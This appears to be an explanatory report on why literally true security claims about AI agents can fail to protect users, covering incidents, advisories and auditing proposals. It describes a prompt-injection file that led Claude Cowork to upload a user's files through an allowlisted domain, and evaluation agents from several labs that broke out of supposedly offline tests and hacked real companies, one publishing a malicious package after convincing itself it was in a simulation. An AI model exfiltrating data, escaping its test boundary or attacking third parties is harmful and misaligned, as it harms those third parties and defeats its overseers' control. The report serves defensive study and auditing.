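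An optional setting closed that route by giving the caller a reference to the data instead of its text. In tests with real MCP services, it stopped leaks through references and did not interrupt unrelated work. It did not help when the caller already knew the secret. Every configuration leaked a secret whose label was missing or wrong, so the protection also depends on whoever labels the data.

### When the attack fails with the control off

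A comparison can measure a control's benefit only if the attack works when the control is off. In one of the two tasks that Zhu and colleagues used to test blocked commands, no attack succeeded in any harness, with the control on or off. The whole improvement therefore came from the other task, where attack success fell from 83% to 2.5%.

The choice of model can make the same difference. When Liu tested live models on AgentDojo tasks, the attacker's text reached gpt-6.1-sol in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attacker's goal. A supplier could truthfully report that no attack succeeded with the control on, although none succeeded with it off either. Liu treats the interception rate for that model as undefined. A DeepSeek model did attempt some attacks, and the gateway and HCP blocked all ten harmful calls it made under their control.

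In a follow-up with three other models, no attack achieved its goal, even without the controls. On tasks with no attack, the agents completed 99% without the controls and about 88% with them, partly because Liu derived the permissions from one reference solution to each task. The follow-up provides little evidence of how well the controls would protect a model that attackers can manipulate more easily.

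Results are also specific to the version tested. Zhu and colleagues kept the version of each harness constant and advise suppliers to repeat such tests after changing how tools work or how permissions apply. In Claude Code, for example, a user can forbid the agent to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, but according to Anthropic, a project's own settings could override that choice before version 2.1.285. A test of the newer version would therefore not show that a developer using an older one had the same protection.

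## Incidents in which the stated control worked and the protection failed

Researchers planned the attacks in those experiments, so they could test only weaknesses they had thought of. Incident reports describe weaknesses that suppliers missed. The stated control failed in some incidents, but in others it worked as described and users still lacked the protection they expected.

### Files that left through an approved domain

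Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, works on a folder that the user chooses. It runs code in a virtual machine, and a proxy limits that code's outbound traffic to domains on an allowlist. The list has to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't function without Anthropic's service.

An outside party showed Anthropic how files could leave through that domain. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a credential for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with that key. The proxy let the traffic through because its destination was on the list, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

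The literal claim was that the agent in Cowork could connect only to approved domains, which implied that private data could not reach an attacker. This held only if approved domains passed data solely to people the user trusted. Anthropic's service, which was on an approved domain, stores files for many customers, and the attacker was one of them. Cowork also keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, but this did not protect the data because the attacker supplied the key.

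Anthropic concluded that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". Later in the same article, it says that its custom allowlist proxy "was the piece that failed". Both statements can be true, because the proxy worked as its designers intended but its design was too limited to protect the data.

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but approving api.anthropic.com had allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. It now suggests thinking of each entry as a grant of capabilities, because an attacker may use any function an approved domain offers.

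To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to its service. The new proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic couldn't make this check on its own servers, where a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's program.

The fix protects Anthropic's own domain. A company that approves a file-sharing site would need a similar check there to avoid the same problem. In Cowork, Q never followed from P, because the product needed Anthropic's service from the start. For another domain, Q might follow from P until the site's owner added an upload feature, months after the customer had approved the site.

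### A trust prompt that came too late

When a developer opens a new project in Claude Code, the program displays the prompt "Do you trust this folder?" The prompt matters because developers often download projects written by strangers. A developer would expect nothing in the folder to take effect until they answer.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could include a command that ran automatically before the prompt asking for the user's agreement appeared. The other two cases worked similarly.

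Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder, and this prompt was supposed to prevent an untrusted folder from affecting their computer. That would have required the program to wait for the user's answer before acting on anything in the folder. Instead, it acted first, so answering "no" came too late. Here too, the stated control had never guaranteed the protection. In each case, Anthropic fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before reading and running a project's settings.

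### Tools that ran without the model's decision

Suppose a supplier sends a model a thousand harmful requests and the model refuses them all. The supplier can truthfully report the refusals, and a buyer may conclude that the agent won't carry out such requests. That conclusion follows only if the harness never runs a tool unless the model requests it. Security advisories from July and August 2026 described three products in which something other than the model's decision could start a tool.

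The clearest example is *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), AWS's advisory about its AgentCore harness. A logged-in user could send a request that made the harness run a tool directly, "without model mediation". The model had no chance to refuse the request, so its record of refusals would have remained accurate.

AWS explains that a caller could still reach only the tools an operator had set up on that harness. An operator who had connected only a search tool was therefore exposed only to unwanted searches. AWS fixed the service by rejecting such requests before they reach the part of the harness that runs tools.

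A second flaw affected software that connects coding agents to Vercel's AI SDK, a developer toolkit. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, untrusted code in the sandbox could call tools on the host machine, including ones that look up secrets or deploy software. The relay for these calls checked which program seemed to be making them, but not whether the model had requested them. The claim "The code runs in a sandbox" would have been true here too, because the code could use the host's tools without leaving the sandbox.

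The repaired relay accepts a call only if its tool and input match a model request that the relay has observed. Each authorisation works once and expires quickly. The harness now enforces a condition that users previously had to assume. NVD lists the same fix for a sister product.

The third flaw was in how Google's Agent Development Kit handled human approval. Google wrote in NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) that an attacker who could alter a session's history could forge a confirmation and run unauthorised tools. The kit didn't compare the confirmation with the original call, or check that the agent had the tool and that the tool needed confirmation. An operator could truthfully say that the history contained a confirmation, but the confirmation didn't show that a person had approved the action. Google rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Kodathala and colleagues found other frameworks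 that also failed to link an approval to the specific action.

These advisories describe what an attacker could have done. They don't report that anyone did it.

### Approvals that become routine

Claude Code originally asked permission before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. The stated control (P) was that the user approved each action, and the intended protection (Q) was that somebody had judged each one safe. Inferring Q from P assumed that users read and understood the requests.

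Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch. The prompts may have protected an attentive new user at first and then stopped doing so, because repeated prompts reduced the user's attention even though the software hadn't changed.

The 93% figure alone doesn't prove inattention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A careful user refuses those 10 and another 60 that are merely unwanted, and so approves 93%. A user who refuses 70 requests at random also approves 93%, but lets through about nine of the 10 harmful ones. Telling these users apart requires knowing how many harmful requests people approve, and Anthropic doesn't give that number. Its evidence for fatigue is the decline in attention.

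Anthropic responded by adding a sandbox where the agent can do routine work without asking, and this cut the number of prompts by 84%. It is unknown whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Some may therefore have switched from reviewing each action to watching the agent and interrupting it, which depends on noticing when it goes wrong.

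Whether the person approving a command understands it also depends on who that person is. Anthropic expected Claude Code's users to be developers who could read a command and judge its risks. It didn't expect that of the office workers who use Cowork, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead. A company that gave Claude Code to its accountants could still say that a person approves every command, but it would have much less reason to believe that the person understands it.

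### Isolation that shut out the customer's monitoring

Many companies run monitoring software on every employee's computer to detect suspicious programs. A security team might say that the software is installed on all the company's laptops (P), and managers would conclude that the team can see what programs on those laptops do (Q). That conclusion holds only if the programs run where the software can inspect them.

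The original version of Cowork used a virtual machine that shut out customers' monitoring software. The software was still running on every laptop, but that no longer meant customers could monitor everything that happened there. The virtual machine was also working as a containment control. Someone who reviewed the customer's claim about monitoring and Anthropic's claim about containment separately could have confirmed both and missed the conflict between them.

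A later change to Cowork made the claim "The agent runs inside a virtual machine" false but, in Anthropic's judgment, had minimal effect on security. Problems starting the virtual machine had made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that runs the agent outside it and left only the agent's code inside. The virtual machine still limited which files and networks that code could reach. Someone who checked only whether the claim was still true would have raised an alarm over this redesign and missed the monitoring problem.

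### Test environments that were not offline

AI companies test whether their models can break into computers, usually without the safeguards that released models have. In a typical exercise, the model must find a piece of information, called a flag, hidden in a practice system. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI broke into real systems during such tests.

| Company | Intended boundary | How models reached the internet | Result |
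|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The prompt told Claude it had no internet access. | A configuration error had left access open. | Claude entered real systems in four incidents. |
| Google | The test environment was supposed to be closed. | It had an unintended connection, according to press reports. | Gemini entered the systems of three companies. |
| OpenAI | Internet access was off for the agents. | The agents exploited flaws in an internal service. | The agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. |

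In the Anthropic case, P was false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that supplied the environments. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped expose the problem.

Google's case appears similar, though less is public. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes it to a third-party test that was apparently set up wrongly. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three instances. This does not show that the model respected the boundary because, as Raftari (2026) points out in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, it stopped only after gaining access.

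Whether OpenAI's claim stayed true depends on its wording. "The agents have no internet access" became false once they found a way out. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that the company "did not enable" internet access in many of the environments, which remained true because it describes a setting. That setting kept the agents offline only if no service they could reach would forward their traffic. They could reach a service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection for downloading them. The agents used a connection that OpenAI had allowed for another purpose, as happened with Cowork's allowlist.

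OpenAI's monitoring also worked without preventing the break-in. An internal team saw some of the forbidden internet access in May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of the agents' earlier communication. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems about two weeks after the June alert. The claim "We monitor our agents for suspicious activity" was true, but monitoring could protect Hugging Face only if the people who received an alert recognised its importance and acted on it.

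In Anthropic's tests, Claude's prompt said incorrectly that there was no internet access, so a real company's website could look like part of the exercise. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. The model had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

### The incident outside the 141,006 runs

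After OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It reported on 30 July that it had found three incidents. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's July count of three incidents was accurate for the 141,006 runs it had reviewed. But Anthropic had used an AI agent's search to choose those runs, and the search missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The conclusion that there were only three incidents depended on the review covering every relevant run, which it never had. Checking the same 141,006 runs again would have produced the same count.

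The precise number may have made the review seem more complete than it was, because readers could see from it how many runs Anthropic had examined but not how many it should have examined.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the method works, though four is a small test. There may also have been milder incidents, or serious ones that the initial scan failed to flag.

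The new total of four incidents covers only the tests that Anthropic investigated. It leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

METR (2026) was more cautious about its own tests. In August it said that it had made an "initial scan", currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and would publish more detail, which made clear that the search was unfinished.

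### Rates, unreported cases and the parties' own accounts

These reports cannot show how often a true claim fails to protect people, because when the claim is true and the protection holds, there is usually no incident to report. After the first two companies disclosed incidents, the law firm Lowenstein warned clients in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures did not establish a pattern across the industry.

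Anthropic's July report doesn't give enough information to calculate a useful break-in rate. Its three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but the total counts runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The report doesn't give the number in which Claude actually connected, and the share of those runs with a break-in could be much higher.

Some cases stay hidden because the victims don't notice them. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected in its first three incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion. Others stay hidden because a company decides not to publish. Google learned in late July of the break-ins that Gemini had carried out in May, and judged that they didn't require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them in September,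 after a newspaper had reported them. Until then, Google was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), but the lack of disclosure didn't mean that its security was better.

Much of what is known about causes comes from the companies involved, and outside investigations may be limited in scope. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the OpenAI incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the break-in at Hugging Face but not the alert of 27 June. OpenAI can truthfully say that independent researchers investigated the incident, but readers still depend mainly on OpenAI's account of the decision to let the test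 continue.

In July, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a model alignment failure, because Claude had believed the real systems were simulated. It based this on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude repeatedly stated that belief. In September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model mostly behaved as before, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The July report had quoted Claude correctly, but those statements were weak evidence of why it acted.

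## Writing a claim so that it can be checked

Readers of Anthropic's July count couldn't tell which runs the review should have covered. Several recent proposals address this kind of gap by having authors state what a claim covers, what evidence would settle it and where it stops applying.

In October 2026 Zhao adapted a rule from auditing. Before accepting a job, an auditor has to ask whether suitable criteria exist and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. Zhao likewise calls a claim about an agent auditable only if its author fixes four things before anyone examines the records:

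- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict from those records

"Our agent is safe" fails this test before an auditor opens a single log.

The verdict is "contradicted" if the records show that even one action in the claim's scope broke the policy. It is "supported" only if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

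### One email claim and five states of the evidence

Zhao demonstrates the method on an invented case. A firm's agent summarises documents from one folder and emails them, and the firm says that "a person approves every external email". Zhao turns this into a claim about a written policy, P-7, which requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm. A grant is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server, which the agent doesn't control. The grant names the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

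| | Original sentence | Auditable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | Every external email | External emails with attachments |
| Period | Not stated | 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Policy | Not stated | P-7, version 3 |
| What counts as approval | Not stated | A grant naming the recipient and attachment |
| Batches | Not stated | One grant may cover several documents for one recipient |
| Records | Not stated | Logs from the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway |

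The auditable claim is narrower than the original sentence. If the agent pasted a confidential document into the body of an email without approval, the original sentence would be false, but the auditable claim would be unaffected because the email had no attachment. The auditable claim is stricter about what counts as approval. A click on "confirm" in the agent's chat window might count under the original sentence, but it doesn't count under P-7.

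Zhao then follows the claim through five states of the evidence.

| State | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable because settings don't show what the agent sent. |
| B | Three logs that agree on one email's recipient and attachment, with the approval four seconds before delivery | This email complied, but the auditor still has to match all the others. |
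| C | An email that a user confirmed in the chat window, with no grant in the server's complete log | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted. |
| D | An email with no grant in the surviving records, from an hour for which the server's log is lost | This email is undecidable. |
| E | A signed agent log that lists three emails, and a gateway log that shows four | The fourth email is undecidable because a person may have sent it from the same account. |

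In state C, the user may well have meant to send the email, but the agent's own interface recorded the confirmation, and nothing tied it to a grant. The firm could argue that its original sentence was true of this email, even though the email broke the policy that was supposed to give the sentence its meaning.

State D is awkward because the firm avoids a possible violation by losing a log. Zhao argues that it would be wrong to call the email a violation, since the grant may have existed, and recommends reporting the lost log as a separate failure. That is fair to an honest operator, but a dishonest one would rather lose a damaging log than keep it. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't settle the question.

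### Three conditions that agents add

Auditors have long compared a company's books with records that the company doesn't write. Such records may not exist for agents, since an agent often writes the only log of its actions and records its own approvals. Zhao therefore adds three conditions and proves that no sound rule can return "supported" if any of them is missing.

The first is independent coverage. Suppose an agent sent two emails, each with a grant, and logged both. In a second case, it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". A mail gateway that records every delivery would reveal the third email.

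Authorization must also be bound to the action's arguments, here the recipient and the attachment. If the independent records show only that somebody approved "an email", that person may have approved a different one. Kodathala and colleagues found this gap in the frameworks that let an action change after approval.

Finally, a signature can show that nobody altered the entries in a log, but not that every action has an entry. In an experiment cited by Zhao, Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness keeps about itself. A hash chain, which links each entry to the one before, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise "tamper-evident logs" even if they omit an email that an investigator needs.

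These proofs assume that the independent systems are accurate and outside the control of the team under audit, and that the team may omit actions but never invents them. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a gateway doesn't cover emails that bypass it. Zhao hasn't tested whether auditors who use the method reach better verdicts.

Claims about test results also need to state what they cover. Zhao's example is a set of rules for detecting agents with more privileges than their tasks need. On Zhao's own benchmark, the rules had an overall F1 score of 0.654. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it. Flagging every agent as over-privileged scored 0.601. The rules did better than that on four of the six data sources but slightly worse on the other two, one of which covered MCP tools. A supplier who quoted 0.654 would be accurate, but a buyer with MCP tools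 would learn little from the overall score.

### What the law and current drafts ask for

Zhao compared the method with guidance available in September 2026. NIST is the US standards agency, the IETF develops internet standards, and OWASP is a nonprofit that works on software security. The EU AI Act is the only document in the table that is law.

| Document | Status | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
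|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. | Which records settle a particular claim |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Same dates | Overseers can understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. | How to show this, since an approval log doesn't |
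| NIST AI 300-1 | First public draft, July 2026 | Public documentation of datasets and models | Whole systems, including their approval steps |
| NIST AI 200-2 | First public draft, August 2026 | Evaluation of AI systems, with a warning that benchmarks often measure proxies | Which records settle a particular claim |
| IETF's AI Identity Management System | Working draft, September 2026 | Tamper-evident audit records, and authorization beyond a local confirmation | Details such as an email's recipient, which its minimum log fields omit |
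| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Published December 2025 | Logs that include such details | Which records settle a particular claim |

The AI Act's earlier date covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and the later one covers products under Annex I. Many agents will fall outside both groups. Brömme also points to the EU's NIS2 directive, which requires cybersecurity management and incident reporting but has no general rules on evidence about AI agents.

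An operator could keep every field in the IETF draft's minimum log and still be unable to settle the March claim. The log would record that the agent asked to send an email, but might not record the recipient. Zhao's comparison doesn't cover two other logging standards, one international and one European, that were near completion in September.

### Stating what a record does not show

Zhao's method produces a verdict on many actions at once. Brömme instead sets out what a single record can support. In his example, a human analyst approves an agent's proposed fix, and the record leads to this claim:

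- **Event:** approval number ae-0042
- **Property:** someone recorded an approval
- **Mechanism:** a signed record, a reference to the preceding record and a hash lodged with an outside service
- **Assumptions:** the approver's key was valid, logging was working, and the approver's role and the policy version are available
- **Limitation:** the record doesn't establish that the approver had authority or decided wisely
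- **Threat scope:** somebody later denies the approval or alters the record

The assumptions here support only P, the claim that someone recorded an approval. Even if they all hold, the fix may not have been safe. The limitation in the fifth line covers this gap, so a supplier who copied only the first four lines into a brochure would invite readers to infer that the fix was safe.

Brömme also proposes measuring coverage, the share of expected events that have a valid record. Suppose a company's workflow rules required 40 approvals last month and its log has valid records of 38. Coverage is 38/40, or 95%. If the company counted the expected approvals from the log, it would get 38/38 and report 100%. The expected number therefore has to come from a source other than the log, and even 100% coverage leaves out events that nobody expected. Brömme hasn't tested the model on a working system.

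### A claim with a boundary

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard statement for agents at banks. They note that US banking regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April guidance on managing model risk. Their working draft, published in September with the nonprofit MLCommons, ties each claim to how independently the agent works, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it.

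In their example, a coding agent may read code, run tests, draft changes and propose them on certain internal services. A person must approve each merge into the main code. The agent may not merge or deploy code, change access controls or read secrets. The claim is valid for one month or until a material change, and it doesn't cover systems that customers use.

The claim no longer holds once the agent operates outside any part of this boundary. That helps a buyer who wants to use the agent for something new, but a supplier whose agent deployed code without permission could use it as an excuse, saying that the claim had lapsed rather than failed. Elsewhere in the draft, Hsu and colleagues say that an agent fails the test if it carries on after leaving its setting, and buyers should insist on that reading.

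The proposal's most useful rule is that an agent qualifies for the tier called T2 only if human approvals are substantive. The logs should show that reviewers take time over requests and sometimes edit or reject them. If reviewers accept requests by reflex, the agent moves to T3, a more autonomous tier, even though the software still requires approval. "A person approves every action" would remain true, but the operator could no longer claim T2. A T2 claim therefore includes the condition that reviewers consider the requests, which is usually only assumed.

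Hsu and colleagues also suggest slipping harmless but incorrect requests into the queue, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. This test would measure inattention, which Anthropic's 93% approval rate does not. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which patterns in a log indicate careful review.

Hsu and colleagues exclude the adequacy of cybersecurity from the scope of a Profile, so a Profile is not a security guarantee. Their scale of actions, for instance, does not account for the risk that an agent with read access leaks data. The draft reports no trials at banks.

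### A claim no stronger than its weakest support

Each Profile also has a headline level that shows how good its evidence is. Level 1 means the bank asserts something, Level 2 means the bank tested it, and Level 3 means an independent assessor tested it. The headline level is the lowest level among the four parts of the claim. If an assessor has tested the controls but the bank only asserts that its reviewers are careful, the Profile's headline level is 1.

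Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, apply the same idea to test results. By "sandbox" they mean the whole experimental setting in which people test an AI system. They grade the evidence from a test on up to fifteen dimensions, such as whether others can repeat it and whether it includes realistic attacks. The grades run from absent through weak and moderate to strong. For a claim D, the rule is:

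**strength of D = the lowest grade among the dimensions that D needs**

One of their examples is an agent that does well in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with self-hosted websites and simulated tools. A supplier might conclude that the agent is safe to use with real accounts. If the tests kept complete records, the evidence is strong on observation and repeatability, but it is weak on attacks if nobody tried prompt injection. There is no evidence that permission controls would contain the agent in a real account, so the supplier's conclusion is unsupported. The tests support the narrower claim that the agent completed the recorded tasks with the tools it had in the sandbox.

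Running the same tasks another thousand times wouldn't change this result, just as more test emails wouldn't help the company whose approvers saw only the subject line.

The rule works only if someone lists every dimension the claim needs. Leaving out the lowest-graded dimension makes the claim look stronger, just as leaving out a side-claim does in an assurance case. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient and require a reason for each choice, but the list still depends on what the claim's author thinks could go wrong. They add that even strong grades on every dimension would not prove the claim.

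### When a precise claim still misleads

Suppose the firm's emails had all complied with P-7, and the firm announced, "Auditors confirmed that a person approved every attachment our agent sent outside the firm in March." Customers might reasonably assume that somebody had read the attachments. The audit wouldn't show this, because a grant records what a person approved, not what they read or understood. Zhao lists the approver's understanding as "out of reach" of the evidence, but a customer who sees only the announcement won't know that.

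In American advertising law, the literal truth of a claim is not a complete defence. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, an omission can be deceptive even when the seller's statements are "not literally misleading", if they lead consumers to a reasonable but false belief. The agency considers the impression made by the whole advertisement, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough to make it deceptive.

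Implied meaning counts because people act on it. The FTC asks whether a statement or omission is likely to affect a consumer's choices, and it presumes harm if consumers would otherwise have chosen differently. A customer who stops checking the agent's emails because "a person approves" them has made such a choice.

A disclaimer may not correct a misleading claim. Listerine's advertiser said that the mouthwash didn't absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds. The FTC held that the disclaimer didn't correct the false message. Its current advertising guidance, which still relies on the 1983 statement, gives the example of an ad that promises weight loss "without dieting" and adds "Diet and exercise required" in small print. The FTC says that this ad is still deceptive.

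Under the rule, an omission isn't deceptive merely because the missing information would have been useful, so a supplier needn't list every possible weakness. Neither the 1983 statement nor the current guidance discusses technical documentation for AI agents.

The rule can apply to suppliers that sell only to other companies. Mondaq's *The FTC Thinks B2B Customers Are Consumers* explains that the relevant section of the FTC Act doesn't limit who counts as a consumer, and that the agency relies on this to protect business customers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted 13 FTC cases since 2024 over misleading claims about AI, the latest announced on 21 May 2026. Seven of the last eight involved marketing to businesses. A public security page that helps to sell an agent is closer to the marketing in those cases than an internal manual or an auditor's worksheet is. A misled buyer can complain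 to the FTC, but the agency doesn't settle individual disputes between companies.

A newer FTC proposal, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 31 July, applies the law on deception to companies that market AI systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposal deals with developers who alter a model's outputs to comply with state laws, whereas the agency's earlier work on AI mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what products can do. The proposal is therefore not a rule about security claims.

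Even where the rule has no legal force, it is a good test of a security claim. Zhao advises operators to keep the completed worksheet with each public claim. That would help an auditor, but many customers will read only the headline, so the headline has to carry the main limits itself. If all the March emails had complied, the firm could write:

In March 2026, a signed-in person approved the recipient and the file for every attachment our agent emailed outside the firm, sometimes approving several files at once. We do not know whether approvers read the files. This check did not cover emails without attachments.

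## Recording assumptions and flagging the changes that break them

The firm's statement about March covers a finished month, so later changes to the agent can't make it misleading. The claim "The model never sees a credential" has no end date, so as long as customers rely on it, somebody has to keep checking its assumptions against changes to the agent, the services the agent uses and the people who can reach it.

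### Safety cases that engineers update during use

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* quotes a rule that operators should compare any change in a system's deployment with the assumptions in its safety case (an assurance case about safety). Standards require revisions to the safety case but offer little advice on making them. One change can require many others, a "ripple effect" that engineers have to trace through badly structured documents.

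Engineers traditionally write a safety case to get a system approved before it enters service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a talk from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the view that goes with this practice, that an argument that needs updating after the system enters service was invalid from the beginning. This is right if one of the argument's assumptions was already false when the system was approved, but not if a later change made it false.

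In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed an alternative in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. With a dynamic safety case, engineers re-evaluate their design-time assumptions while the system runs. They can use safety performance indicators, which are operational measurements relevant to particular claims in the case. For the email claim, one indicator might be the time approvers spend on each message. If the median fell from 40 seconds to 3, a person would still be approving every email, but the company would have reason to doubt that anyone was reading them.

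Agents need this kind of monitoring because their make-up keeps changing. In *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases*, Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues (2022) point out that cooperating robots can combine services in too many ways for engineers to assure every combination in advance. The same is true of an agent whose users keep adding tools. However, *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which looks for suitable indicators for robots that work beside people, reports that practical applications are still scarce.

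### Defeater Cards

Operators can monitor an assumption only if somebody has written down what would put it in doubt. In June 2026, Gohar and colleagues published the Defeater Card, a form for recording such doubts, or defeaters. To create it, they reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and arranged the card around six questions.

| Part of the card | What the author fills in |
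|---|---|
| Details | Identifier, type, version, date, and status (such as open, mitigated or residual) |
| What? | The claim or evidence in doubt, the doubt itself and how it came to light |
| Why? | The reason for raising it, the premises behind it and how serious it is |
| Who? | The expertise of the people involved, and any automated tools |
| When? | The event that triggers it, how often it occurs and at what stage of the system's life |
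| Where? | The component and the operating conditions |
| How? | Monitoring, mitigation, the limits of the mitigation and the remaining risk |

Four of the criteria matter most for a claim that has to hold up after its first review. The card should state the premises behind the doubt, so that a reviewer can reopen it if one of them changes. It should give the scope, because nobody can test a doubt that might apply anywhere. It should name the events that call for a new evaluation. And it should record the risk that remains after mitigation, which people otherwise tend to forget once somebody marks the doubt as settled.

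One example card concerns a drone that combines radio signals, radar and a camera to detect other aircraft. The safety argument relied on several sensors being better than one. According to the card, badly calibrated sensors can make each other's errors worse, so that the drone alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. Low-sun glare or partial cloud triggers the problem, and the mitigation stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun.

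With these entries side by side, a reviewer can see that the description also mentions radar clutter, which limiting the camera's angle would not fix. The card's status is "open", and it lists missed aircraft among the remaining risks.

Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an operator nothing to monitor. Their card format makes such an entry look incomplete, but authors still have to think of the right doubt themselves. They haven't tested the cards with users, and they warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills in cards for minor doubts and leaves out serious ones.

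### Evidence that no longer applies

A change rarely makes all the old evidence useless. *SCAFFOLD* (Cho and Gupta, 2026) proposes a way to decide what evidence an operator can keep for agent skills, which are scripts and procedures that an agent saves and reuses. A skill that passed its tests may still run after a change, but those tests may no longer justify running it.

Their unit is the warranted reuse claim, which has six parts. One of their examples, with some details added, looks like this:

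- Artifact: version 3 of a script that writes sales reports
- Context: the company's live database, through a login that can delete records
- Proposition: the script can run here without changing any records
- Evidence: tests on a practice copy of the database, through a read-only login
- Assumption: the login cannot change records
- Defeater: this login can delete them

Each piece of evidence supports the proposition only under certain premises. Cho and Gupta's rule is:

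**Old evidence counts in a new context only if every premise it depends on still holds there.**

The check on each premise returns true, false or unknown, and an unknown doesn't count as support. In the example, the old tests can still show that the script formats its reports correctly, but they no longer show that it can't delete records, because that conclusion depended on the read-only login.

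*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) similarly separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to present conditions. Suppose a company tests a trading agent in calm markets, and then the market collapses. The agent, its tools and its credentials haven't changed, and the test results are still genuine, but they are now weak evidence of how the agent will trade. In Shajari's design, the agent would lose some of its authority, for instance by needing human approval for each trade. A record of assumptions therefore has to include conditions that the operator doesn't control.

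Cho and Gupta's rule fails if the list of premises is incomplete, as they show with a backup script. The script's test confirms that the backup file exists and that its checksum, a value for detecting altered data, is correct. A database upgrade changes neither but makes the file useless for restoring data. Nobody had listed "the file can be restored" as a premise, so the rule accepts the old test. Cho and Gupta ran no experiments, and they say existing assurance methods might make equally good decisions with the same information.

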